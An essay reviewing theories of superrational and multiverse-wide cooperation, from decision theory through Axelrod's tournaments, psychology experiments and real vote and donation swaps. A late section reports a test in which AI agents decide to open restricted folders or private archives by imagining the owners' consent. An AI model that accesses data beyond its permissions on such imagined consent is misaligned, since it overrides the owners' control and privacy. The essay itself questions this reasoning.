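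An agent can stop ordinary cooperation with a partner that defects and still cooperate superrationally with others who share the partner's values. Suppose two charities share an office and one stops paying its half of the rent. The other can end the arrangement for ordinary reasons. But the missed rent gives it no superrational reason to start working against the non-paying charity's cause, because that cause may have supporters elsewhere whose choices do correlate with its own.

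### The donation circle

Oesterheld's donation circle shows how ordinary reciprocity weakens when it has to pass through several people. Each of six people can choose C, which gives the next person $5, or D, which gives herself $2. When they play repeatedly and everyone copies the person before her, a gift eventually comes back to the giver, and no one gains by doing otherwise. But any of the other five can stop it from coming back by choosing D.

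The incentive fades quickly. Suppose that receiving a gift makes each person 80 percentage points more likely to give one. In a circle of six, the first person's gift then makes the last person about 33 points (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) more likely to give to the first. The expected return is $1.64, less than the $2 the first person gave up. For comparison, suppose a superrational player thinks that her choosing C makes it 80 points more likely that the person before her also chooses C.

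| People in the circle | Expected return from reciprocity | Expected return from superrationality |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| **3** | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| **6** | $1.64 | $4.00 |
| **20** | $0.07 | $4.00 |

Superrationality doesn't weaken as the circle grows because it depends only on how similar each pair of neighbours is. In a circle of six, reciprocity is worthwhile only if each gift makes the next one at least 83 points more likely, and in a circle of twenty the figure is 95. A superrational player needs 40 points in a circle of any size. (These calculations ignore the chance that the game ends before the gift has gone all the way round, which would weaken reciprocity further.)

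An 80-point correlation is an optimistic assumption, though. If a player's choice makes it only 30 points more likely that her neighbour will do the same, she can expect $1.50 back and should take the $2, however small the circle is. Superrationality doesn't weaken with distance, but it may be too weak to justify cooperation at any distance. Two people who can watch and respond to each other will usually do better by relying on reciprocity.

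### Why only far-reaching rules need superrationality

According to Gloor, the mild rule makes sense even without superrationality, which is appealing because it may allow people to give other values even more weight. For example, if an agent expects to get back 20% of whatever benefit she provides, through gratitude, reputation and other ordinary effects, she should help when others gain more than five times what she gives up. If she also thinks her cooperation is evidence that distant agents will give her help worth another 30% of the benefit, her expected return rises to 50%, and she should help when others gain more than twice what she gives up.

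She should do a favour that provides 20 points for every point she gives up even if she rejects superrationality, and refuse one that provides only 1.2 points even if she accepts it. Superrationality changes her decision only for favours that provide between 2 and 5 points. An agent who follows the mild rule mostly does favours that provide far more than she gives up, so she would lose little if superrationality were wrong. An agent who always maximises the compromise utility function also does favours that provide only 1.2 points. These require an expected return of at least 83%, which ordinary effects will seldom provide unless someone enforces repayment.

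Enforcement is an important exception, because two firms with a reliable contract can make large sacrifices for each other without a special theory of decisions. Whether an agent needs superrationality therefore depends less on how much she sacrifices than on how much of it she can expect to recover in other ways.

Gloor also warns against confusing the two kinds of cooperation when people with different values work together. It is doubtful whether their choices correlate much, and being able to check on each other may destroy any correlation. A person who can see whether her partner has done his share doesn't need her own choice as evidence of what he did. An updateless agent, who keeps to the policy she would have chosen before looking, might still cooperate. Multiverse-wide cooperation doesn't require a correlation between the partners' choices. In Gloor's account, each partner has a reason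 to be reliable because cheating would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere are neglecting the cheater's values. The local partners are useful because they know what they want and can share the work.

### The objection from causal decision theory

Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, say that an agent's decisions "influence" what similar agents do, even if those agents never observe her. They put the word in quotation marks because no physical influence is involved, and a causal decision theorist sees no reason to act on it. In the donation game, the other players' replies don't depend on hers, so she gets $5 more by choosing D, whatever they reply.

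The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a choice between two bets that makes this reasoning look much less secure. You must take one of two bets on whether a statement written on a slip of paper is true. The statement is that the past was such that it would cause you to take bet 2.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

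Bet 1 pays $9 more than bet 2 whether the statement on the paper is true or false, and you can't change the past, so causal decision theory seems to recommend bet 1. But if the past determines your choice, the statement is true only when you take bet 2, so you win $1 with bet 2 and lose $1 with bet 1. Most people would presumably take bet 2. Some defenders of causal decision theory have revised it to avoid the loss. Others question whether this is a genuine choice, since the statement is about the choice itself.

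The view that people should treat their choices as evidence has an awkward example too. In the version Oesterheld discusses, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although the gum itself protects them. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum. But chewing is evidence of having the gene, so someone who treats her choices as evidence seems to have a reason not to chew.

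Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the gene causes this correlation by affecting people's choices, whereas the players in the donation game choose alike because they reason alike. Under some decision theories, only correlations that come from similar reasoning matter. The second reply is that the gene probably works by making people want gum, so someone who refuses it because of an argument about evidence learns nothing new about her genes. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on.

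The second reply could also weaken the case for superrationality. If an agent already knows how she and the others reason, her final choice may give her little further evidence of what they will do.

No experiment can settle the dispute, because it is about what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. If she cooperates with her copy and wins, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have won more by defecting. Oesterheld concludes from philosophers' answers to a closely related puzzle that most of them reject superrationality.

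He thinks causal decision theorists may still have some reason to cooperate. A causal decision theorist would accept superrationality towards copies of herself made after she commits to it, because her commitment causes theirs. On one interpretation of quantum physics, the universe constantly splits into branches, creating such copies. But recent copies would mostly share her values and have little to trade with her. He also points out that even a firm believer in causal decision theory should allow some chance that it is wrong. In a large enough universe, far more depends on her choice under the alternatives, so even a small chance that one of them is right might determine what she should do.

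That last argument resembles a swindle in which a stranger promises an enormous reward with a tiny probability. Oesterheld answers a similar objection to relying on weak correlations with many agents by comparing them to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. We can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. Likewise, an agent with a small chance of correlating with each of a billion others can be nearly certain of correlating with many.

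This works only if the chances are independent. If superrationality itself is a mistake, they all disappear, however many agents there are. So the comparison helps someone who accepts the theory but thinks each correlation is weak, not someone who doubts the theory.

### How much correlation there is between actual people

A person who accepts the theory may still find that it gives her little reason to help her neighbours. Gary Drescher, whose account of superrationality Oesterheld considers the most thorough, argues that it gives even an egoist reason to behave altruistically. For instance, someone's decision to rescue a drowning stranger is evidence that others would rescue her. Oesterheld doubts this because the rescuer probably already knows how people decide whether to rescue someone, and they don't do it by thinking about superrationality.

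He gives several reasons for expecting ordinary cooperation to matter more on Earth. Weak correlations add up to something important only across a great many agents, and the Earth has comparatively few. People also don't seem to reason superrationally very often. Evolution could in principle have favoured such reasoning, since people have often faced prisoner's dilemmas with relatives who think much as they do, so its rarity suggests that it wasn't especially useful. Evolution could also have made people cooperate with relatives by instinct. People usually meet repeatedly and can see how others behave, so sensible people can achieve a lot of cooperation through reciprocity alone.

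If most people don't think superrationally, an agent who gives to another group's cause because of an argument about correlation gets little evidence about what people who have never considered the argument will do. This is why Oesterheld looks to the multiverse for correlated agents. DiGiovanni objects that an agent's choices may correlate mainly with those of agents who share its values, and this objection applies in the multiverse too. If he is right, superrationality gives little support to the far-reaching rules, but Tomasik's ordinary reasons for the mild rule are unaffected.

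Oesterheld thinks an agent can't exploit the correlation by becoming someone who always does the opposite of what the others do. If her choices don't correlate with anyone else's, she gains nothing from the change, because she could simply defect. If they do correlate, her decision to change is evidence that the others are changing too, so she should expect more defection.

### Unknown values and infinite worlds

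A further objection to cooperating across the multiverse is that nobody knows how common any particular value system is elsewhere, so an agent should simply promote her own. Oesterheld replies that the agent doesn't know how common her own values are either. People on Earth disagree a great deal, and she has no reason to assume that most distant agents share her values. The objection would be stronger for someone from a planet where everybody had the same values.

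A second objection is that distant agents may respond to an agent's choices in strange ways she can't foresee, and the harm could outweigh the benefits. But any such responses would occur whether or not she thinks about superrationality, so ignoring the subject would not make her decisions safer. The objection would be stronger if she had some reason to expect the unforeseen responses to be worse when she cooperates.

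The multiverse may also be infinite. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain a dollar, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains two, so adding up the gains can't show that cooperation is better than defection. Philosophers have proposed other ways to compare infinite totals, but none is fully satisfactory. Any ethical view that adds up value across an infinite world has this problem, and Oesterheld expects a solution to leave most of his conclusions intact.

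### People who pretend to believe

People on Earth could also abuse superrationality in their dealings with each other. A sceptic who is sure it doesn't work has an incentive to feign enthusiasm, collect help from believers and do nothing for them in return. Gloor acknowledges this problem but thinks such pretence would be a terrible idea, because it would damage the community's ability to reason honestly and because the ordinary arguments against clever cheating still apply.

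These are reasons for the sceptic not to cheat, but they don't help others recognise him. A group can protect itself by judging members by what they contribute, not by what they say they believe. It might start with small exchanges and make larger ones only with people who have kept their word. This kind of checking may remove any correlation between the members' choices. But if Gloor is right that the correlation that matters is with agents far away, the members lose little by checking.

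## How simple rules have fared in experiments and in use

Nobody appears to have tested the proposed cooperation rules as a whole. A direct test would recruit groups with different values, ask some of them to follow a rule, and compare how well each group did, by its own standards, with how well it would have done alone. The nearest studies cover only parts of such a test. Some measure how many points simple rules earn in artificial games. Others find that people or language models reason in ways that resemble the rules. This is weaker evidence, because people can follow a rule without anybody gaining from it.

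### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out how best to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first. Fourteen researchers each submitted a program, which played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none.

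*Tit for tat*, the simplest of the fourteen programs, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with 600 for constant mutual cooperation and 200 for constant mutual defection. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. When two nice programs met, each scored about 600, three times what they would have scored by mutual defection.

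Reciprocity differs from applying a threshold to each round. If the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3, a ratio of 1.5. If the partner defects, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4, a ratio of 4. A player who applied a threshold of 3 to each round separately would therefore cooperate only with defectors. Tit for tat does the opposite, and succeeds because its partner's next move depends on its own.

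The evidence for tit for tat is weaker than the evidence for nice programs in general. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores of every match in the first tournament. Its first author, Amnon Rapoport, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat. Tit for tat's average score was only 4 points higher than the runner-up's, and it owed that lead to a single opponent, against which it scored 597 and the runner-up scored 310. Without that opponent, the runner-up would have won with an average of 514 to tit for tat's 498.

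Rapoport and his co-authors also tried a format in which the 15 programs were divided into three groups of five and the winner of each group went to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. The format therefore affected which nice program won, but one of the eight nice programs still won 99.7% of the time.

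Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and tit for tat won again. This second win didn't independently confirm the first, because the entrants had read about the first tournament and many had designed programs to resemble tit for tat or to get on well with it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the programs' original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so the original result depended partly on chance. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner seems to be choosing at random or defecting most of the time.

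| Tournament | How tit for tat did |
|---|---|
| **Axelrod's first, as he ran it** | First of 15 |
| **The first, replayed in two stages** | Won 11% of replays |
| **The second, replayed 25,000 times** | Won about 63% of replays |
| **The second, plus strategies from a later tournament** | Fourth |
| **The second, with a 1% chance of error in each move** | Below tenth |
| **The second, plus 209 newer strategies** | Below sixteenth |

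Adding a few newer strategies made little difference. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments that included one to four of them. It did badly only when the newer strategies outnumbered the original programs or when players made mistakes.

Mistakes are a problem for tit for tat because it retaliates against all of them. Suppose two players both use it and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting for 1 point each. In a long game with occasional accidents, each of the four combinations of moves occurs in about a quarter of the rounds, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Two players who each forgive a third of defections do much better, because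 after an accident they retaliate only twice between them, on average, before cooperation resumes.

Tomasik's advice to stop helping value systems whose supporters defect carries the same risk. He warned that defections by large organisations are hard to recognise. Two movements that followed his advice strictly could keep punishing each other over a misunderstanding. They could stop if one occasionally helped the other despite an apparent defection.

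*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) examined 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments with randomly chosen players, match lengths and error rates. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. Axelrod had advised players to be nice, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, not to envy their partners' scores and not to be too clever. The results support reciprocating, and being nice if errors are rare or matches are long. But successful strategies were often clever and a little envious, and they did best when they cooperated about as often as the average player in the tournament. A fixed level of generosity will therefore be too high in some groups and too low in others.

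Some of the most successful newer strategies had an advantage because their designers had trained them against many of the same opponents. An earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), also found that programs which mostly defect did best once the chance of a match ending after each round reached about 10%. In a mixed field, a defector meets many players who don't retaliate effectively, and a short match gives the others little time to respond. Against tit for tat alone, a player does best by always cooperating as long as the chance of the match ending after each round is below one in three.

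Glynatsi and Knight also describe an anniversary tournament in 2004 with 233 entries. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another. Most of them sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a chosen few, and the team took the top three places. Their success depended on cooperating only within the team. All 60 served the same aim, so their sacrifices didn't benefit anyone who wanted something different.

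The players in all these tournaments have opposed interests in that each wants points for itself. But the points are on a common scale, and every player knows exactly what each move is worth to the other. Agents with different moral aims seldom have such a scale or such knowledge, and the cooperation rules exist largely for that reason. The tournaments show that simple conditional rules can produce large gains when these difficulties are absent.

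### Whether people cooperate by default

A simple rule saves effort only if people can apply it without much thought. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that many people already cooperate in roughly this way. According to their theory, which *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014) develops further, cooperating usually benefits people in everyday life, so they make a habit of it and carry that habit into unfamiliar situations. If they stop to think, they may notice that selfishness would benefit them more in that case.

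In one of their experiments, four strangers each got $4 and decided how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four. A player who contributed $1 got 50 cents back and gave 50 cents to each of the others, so she gave up 50 cents to provide $1.50, a ratio of 3. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with $8. If one kept her $4 while the rest contributed theirs, she ended up with $10 and they each got $6.

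The experimenters told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. Among players who followed these instructions, the hurried ones contributed more. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues describe how 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with 3,596 people. Rand helped with the protocol, and the laboratories registered their plans in advance. The table shows how much more the hurried players contributed, in percentage points of the maximum.

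| Players included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Only those who kept to the time limits** | 15.31 | 10.37 |
| **Everyone** | 8.6 | −0.37 |

In the replication, about 66% of the hurried players took too long, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. Excluding those who broke the rules therefore removes most of the slow deciders from the hurried group and hardly any from the other. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 70%, the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%, and hurrying changes nobody's contribution. The average is 60% in both groups. Excluding the slow deciders from only the hurried group raises its average to 70%, so hurrying seems to have raised contributions by 10 points.

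Including everyone avoids this bias, but it can hide an effect if most people ignore the instruction. If hurrying had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the third of participants who obeyed and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points. The laboratories found almost no difference. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with selection bias and with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

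Myrseth and Wollbrant (2017), in *Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited*, question whether the hurried decisions were intuitive. Most took over four seconds, which is long enough to think. Among the few faster decisions, the slower ones seemed more cooperative, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) points out that players could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. It reports that extreme time pressure reduced cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when the time limit was on the instruction screen itself.

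Other experiments support the theory. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014) reports that hurried players contributed more even when the experimenters presented the game as a competition. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Isler, Maule and Starmer also found support, using tests designed to avoid the earlier problems. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found that intuition favoured cooperation in games where selfishness always pays better.

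A later meta-analysis of 82 experiments by Johannesson, Tinghög and colleagues (2020) found a smaller overall effect. Six of the experiments encouraged people to rely on emotion, and without those six, intuition had no detectable effect. Telling people to follow their feelings may make them think the experimenter wants generosity, so these six experiments are weak evidence of what people do by habit.

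Any such habit may also be short-lived. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022), players met a series of partners and played several rounds with each. They cooperated most at the start of each pairing. Once they had some experience with a partner, they responded to what that partner did, and time pressure made no difference.

It would matter if people did cooperate by default, because players in this game gain when they all contribute more. If all four contribute another 10% of their money, each ends up 40 cents richer. But all four want money, and they know from the instructions exactly how to provide it. A person in a hurry can be generous with money but can't guess what a stranger with unfamiliar moral views would want her to do. Gloor suggests setting aside an hour to think about one such value system to deal with that problem, and these experiments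 don't test that suggestion.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People also use more deliberate shortcuts, such as *universalisation*, which means judging an act by imagining that everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. In 2020, the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues studied this by describing a lake where someone wants to use a powerful new fishing hook. The fish will survive if a few people use it, but not if many do. People judged using the hook less acceptable when many others were interested in it, even though nobody else was using it and one person's catch would do no harm.

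Universalisation resembles the last rule on Oesterheld's list, which is to ask whether cooperators with other values would reach the same decision. Both rules stop an agent from making an exception for herself. But an agent who universalises considers what would happen if everyone did the same thing, while under Oesterheld's rule, agents in different positions can act differently.

Universalisation can rule out something that a few people could safely do, as an invented version of the lake example shows. Suppose the lake can support five of the new hooks, each hook gives its user 3 extra points, and twelve people want one. If all twelve used the hook, the fish would disappear, so under universalisation nobody may use it. That protects the fish but gives up the 15 points that five users could have gained. The group would do better by drawing lots for five permits. If only four people wanted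 the hook, all four could use it under universalisation, and no points would be lost.

The study shows that people reason in this way, and such reasoning could protect a lake. But everyone at the lake wants fish, whereas a conservationist and an angler might both ask what would happen if everyone fished and still disagree about whether the result was bad.

Levine and her collaborators have also studied cases where people set a rule aside because they think everyone affected would agree to it. In one kind of story, a wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The stranger needs an answer today, and the neighbour can't be reached. Normally, Hank shouldn't touch the property without permission. But if the stranger offers $1 million for replacing one flower in a flowerbed with a plastic one, many people think Hank may do it. They seem to imagine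 that the neighbour would consent if asked, because the loss is tiny and the gain is so large. Psychologists call this reasoning *virtual bargaining*.

The benefit is enormous compared with the loss, as the mildest cooperation rule requires. But an agent who follows that rule gives up something of her own, and the flower Hank gives up belongs to his neighbour. The neighbour gains only if Hank shares the money, which the story says he can use however he likes. Otherwise the imagined agreement produces no gain from trade, because Hank gains a lot while his neighbour, who never actually agreed, ends up slightly worse off.

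### Approximating an agreement with limited effort

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) combines these shortcuts in a single theory. *Contractualism* is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms exactly takes too much information and time, so *resource-rational contractualism* recommends approximating them, with more effort when accuracy matters more. Levine and colleagues propose the theory as an account of how people reason and as a guide for AI systems that must deal with people whose values differ.

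Gloor chose cooperation heuristics for much the same reason. But his agents follow a rule because similar agents elsewhere will probably follow it too, and resource-rational contractualism does not depend on this assumption.

An agent can simplify the theory in two ways. She can replace a real negotiation with a simulated one or with the stored result of an earlier one, and she can settle a whole class of cases at once. The table below shows the nine combinations.

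| What the parties settle | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One case** | Everyone affected meets | Virtual bargaining | Following a precedent |
| **How much weight each person's welfare gets** | A health body negotiates priorities | Working out what weight an action implies | Using weights agreed earlier |
| **A general rule** | A legislature debates a law | Universalisation | Following an existing rule |

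The top left corner is the most accurate and takes the most effort, and the bottom right is the quickest and least accurate. An agent who can move between them can also tell when a rule has stopped making sense. In one example, a town forbids noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and are happy for it to go on late. Someone who understands the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement will see that it has no purpose that night.

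Levine and colleagues also suggest a formula for choosing between methods. It uses the product of everyone's gains, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises. The agent should pick the method m with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C

where Δu₁ is what the first person gains from the arrangement that method m produces, and C is what the method costs in time, computation and gathering information. A slow method is worthwhile if it improves the expected product by more than its extra cost.

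Subtracting the cost creates a problem because the result then depends on the scale of each utility function. Suppose that following a rule gives two people 2 points each, for a product of 4, and simulating a negotiation gives them 3 each, for a product of 9. If the simulation's cost is 4 higher than the rule's, the simulation still wins by 5 to 4. Halving all the second person's numbers doesn't change what she prefers, but the rule then scores 2 and the simulation scores 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so the agent should follow the rule. The formula therefore requires comparing people's utilities, which the Nash solution avoids. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise the idea.

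### A test on language models

The same paper tests the theory on four language models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini). The researchers wrote their instructions using 130 versions of the Hank story, then tried them on 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule. In the 120 "easy" cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the 120 "hard" cases, it would benefit everyone involved and do little harm.

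In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a single figure from a collaborator's restricted folder to complete a $1 million grant proposal. The collaborator is unreachable, and a settings error has left the file readable. In the matching easy case, the assistant wants a date for a footnote, and the folder contains patients' confidential genetic data.

The researchers gave each model four kinds of instruction. In the first, they asked only for an answer. In the second, they told the model to find the obvious rule and apply it, and in the third, to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. In the fourth, they told it to use the rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and the negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were higher.

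All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases, whatever their instructions. On the hard cases, models that applied the rule wrote little but often got the wrong answer. Those that simulated a negotiation almost always got the right answer but wrote the most. Models that chose their own method came in between, usually applying the rule in easy cases and negotiating more often in hard ones. This helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

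The test shows that the models could follow the instructions and save effort by doing so, but it is much weaker evidence that they found good compromises. The researchers decided the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation instructions told the models to look for the same thing. In every hard case, the right answer was to break the rule. The instructions for choosing a method also pointed to unusual, high-stakes cases, which is how the researchers had designed the hard ones.

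The stories also supply facts that a real agent would have to find out. In another hard case, an assistant needs an email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe. In the story, the email isn't sensitive and Chloe wants the project to succeed. DeepSeek R1 simulated her side of the negotiation and concluded that she would consent. Outside the test, an agent would have to judge whether the email was sensitive, and if it wanted the project to succeed, it would have a motive to imagine that Chloe would agree. The biased students in the lawsuit experiments made a similar mistake when they predicted what a neutral judge would decide.

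Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't represent the range of decisions AI agents face, and that the amount of text a model produces is only a rough measure of effort. They also say more work is needed to show that the extra effort is what improves the answers. They mention an earlier simulation, from 2024, that is closer to a test of gains. Language-model agents had to share a limited resource, and universalisation looked like a promising way to help them cooperate. But those agents all wanted the same resource, as did the people at the lake.

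### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has used several ideas from the cooperation rules to divide up its own money. It supports causes that are hard to compare, such as global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. How much each deserves depends on moral questions, including how much weight to give to animals and future generations.

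In January 2018, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained that the organisation planned to divide its money between *worldviews*, or sets of moral and practical assumptions, and let each budget follow its own worldview's standards. If it estimated the value of every grant on one scale and funded only the best, a small change in the assumptions might move nearly all the money from one cause to another. He expected at least half of the money to go to work focused on the long-term future, and roughly a tenth to straightforward charity of the kind most people would recognise.

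Karnofsky treated the worldviews somewhat like people who could make deals. One such deal was a *fairness agreement*, which they would have accepted before they knew which of them would gain most from the money. In Oesterheld's cake machine example, the same reasoning favoured fixing the weights early. Karnofsky also proposed an exception for outlier opportunities. If one worldview has the chance to do an extraordinary amount of good, and another would lose only an ordinary amount, the organisation should take the opportunity. Oesterheld's rule about value systems that are hard to benefit has a similar purpose.

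The exception benefits everyone only if the outlier opportunities are spread among the worldviews. Suppose $10 million normally does 10 points of good by the standards of whichever worldview spends it, but would do 100 if spent on an outlier opportunity. If two worldviews each get one such opportunity and the other pays for it, each gains 100 points and loses 10. If only one worldview gets them, the other loses 10 points every time. The losing worldview might still have accepted the exception in advance, when either could have been the one to get the opportunities.

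Coefficient Giving still funds work on health, farm animals and catastrophic risks, so it continues to support several worldviews. This does not show that the 2018 principles determine how much each one gets. It also does not show how much the worldviews have gained, since nobody knows how much good each would have done if the organisation had divided its money differently.

The arrangement also avoids the main difficulty of cooperating with others, which is that one party might take its share and then refuse to pay for another's outlier opportunity. That can't happen here because the same organisation controls every budget. Two separate foundations would have to trust each other, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how extraordinary its own opportunities were.

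### Swapping votes and donations

People with different values sometimes trade directly. Ord's main real example in *Moral Trade* is vote swapping. In the 2000 American presidential election, some voters favored the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, but preferred the Democrat, Al Gore, to the Republican, George W. Bush. A vote for Nader in a closely contested state could help Bush win, so websites put Nader supporters in those states in touch with Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. Each would vote for the other's candidate.

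Nader got as many votes nationally as he would have without the swap, and Gore got an extra vote where it might decide the election. The Gore supporter gave up a vote that almost certainly would not have mattered, so the trade resembles helping others when it takes little sacrifice. The gain comes from the two voters living in different places, and neither has to change their mind about who should be president.

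The ballot is secret, so neither voter can check what the other did, which makes factual trust difficult. If the Nader supporter breaks the promise, the Gore supporter has wasted a vote in a state where it hardly mattered. If the Gore supporter breaks it, Nader loses a vote, but the Nader supporter has still helped keep out the candidate they liked least. The trade is therefore fairly safe for both, which may be why strangers were willing to try it.

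Counterfactual trust, meaning trust that the other person would have voted differently without the swap, is even harder to establish. A Nader supporter who was afraid of Bush might have voted for Gore anyway, in which case the swap gives Nader an extra vote and does nothing for Gore. Even the Nader supporter may not know how they would have voted, so counting agreed swaps doesn't measure how much either side gained.

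Swaps can also involve people's habits and donations. In one of Ord's examples, a person who cares about animals agrees to give money to fight poverty, and in return someone who cares about poverty gives up meat. Both prefer this arrangement to keeping their old habits. Proving that someone has gone years without eating meat is harder than proving a donation, which only takes a receipt.

These trades are closer than any of the experiments to cooperation between agents with different values. When two people swap voluntarily, each presumably expects to gain by their own standards, and nobody has to put their values on a common scale. But traders find a partner and agree on terms, whereas the cooperation rules are mainly for agents who have to act without doing either. A successful swap therefore shows that there was something to gain, but it doesn't show that the two people would have found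 it by each following a simple rule.

Swaps are also vulnerable to legal threats. In 2000, California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute the people behind one of the vote-swapping websites. A federal appeals court ruled that the constitution's protection of free speech covers such swaps, but not until 2007, too late for that election. Repledge never got beyond testing, so there is no record of what donors on either side would have gained.
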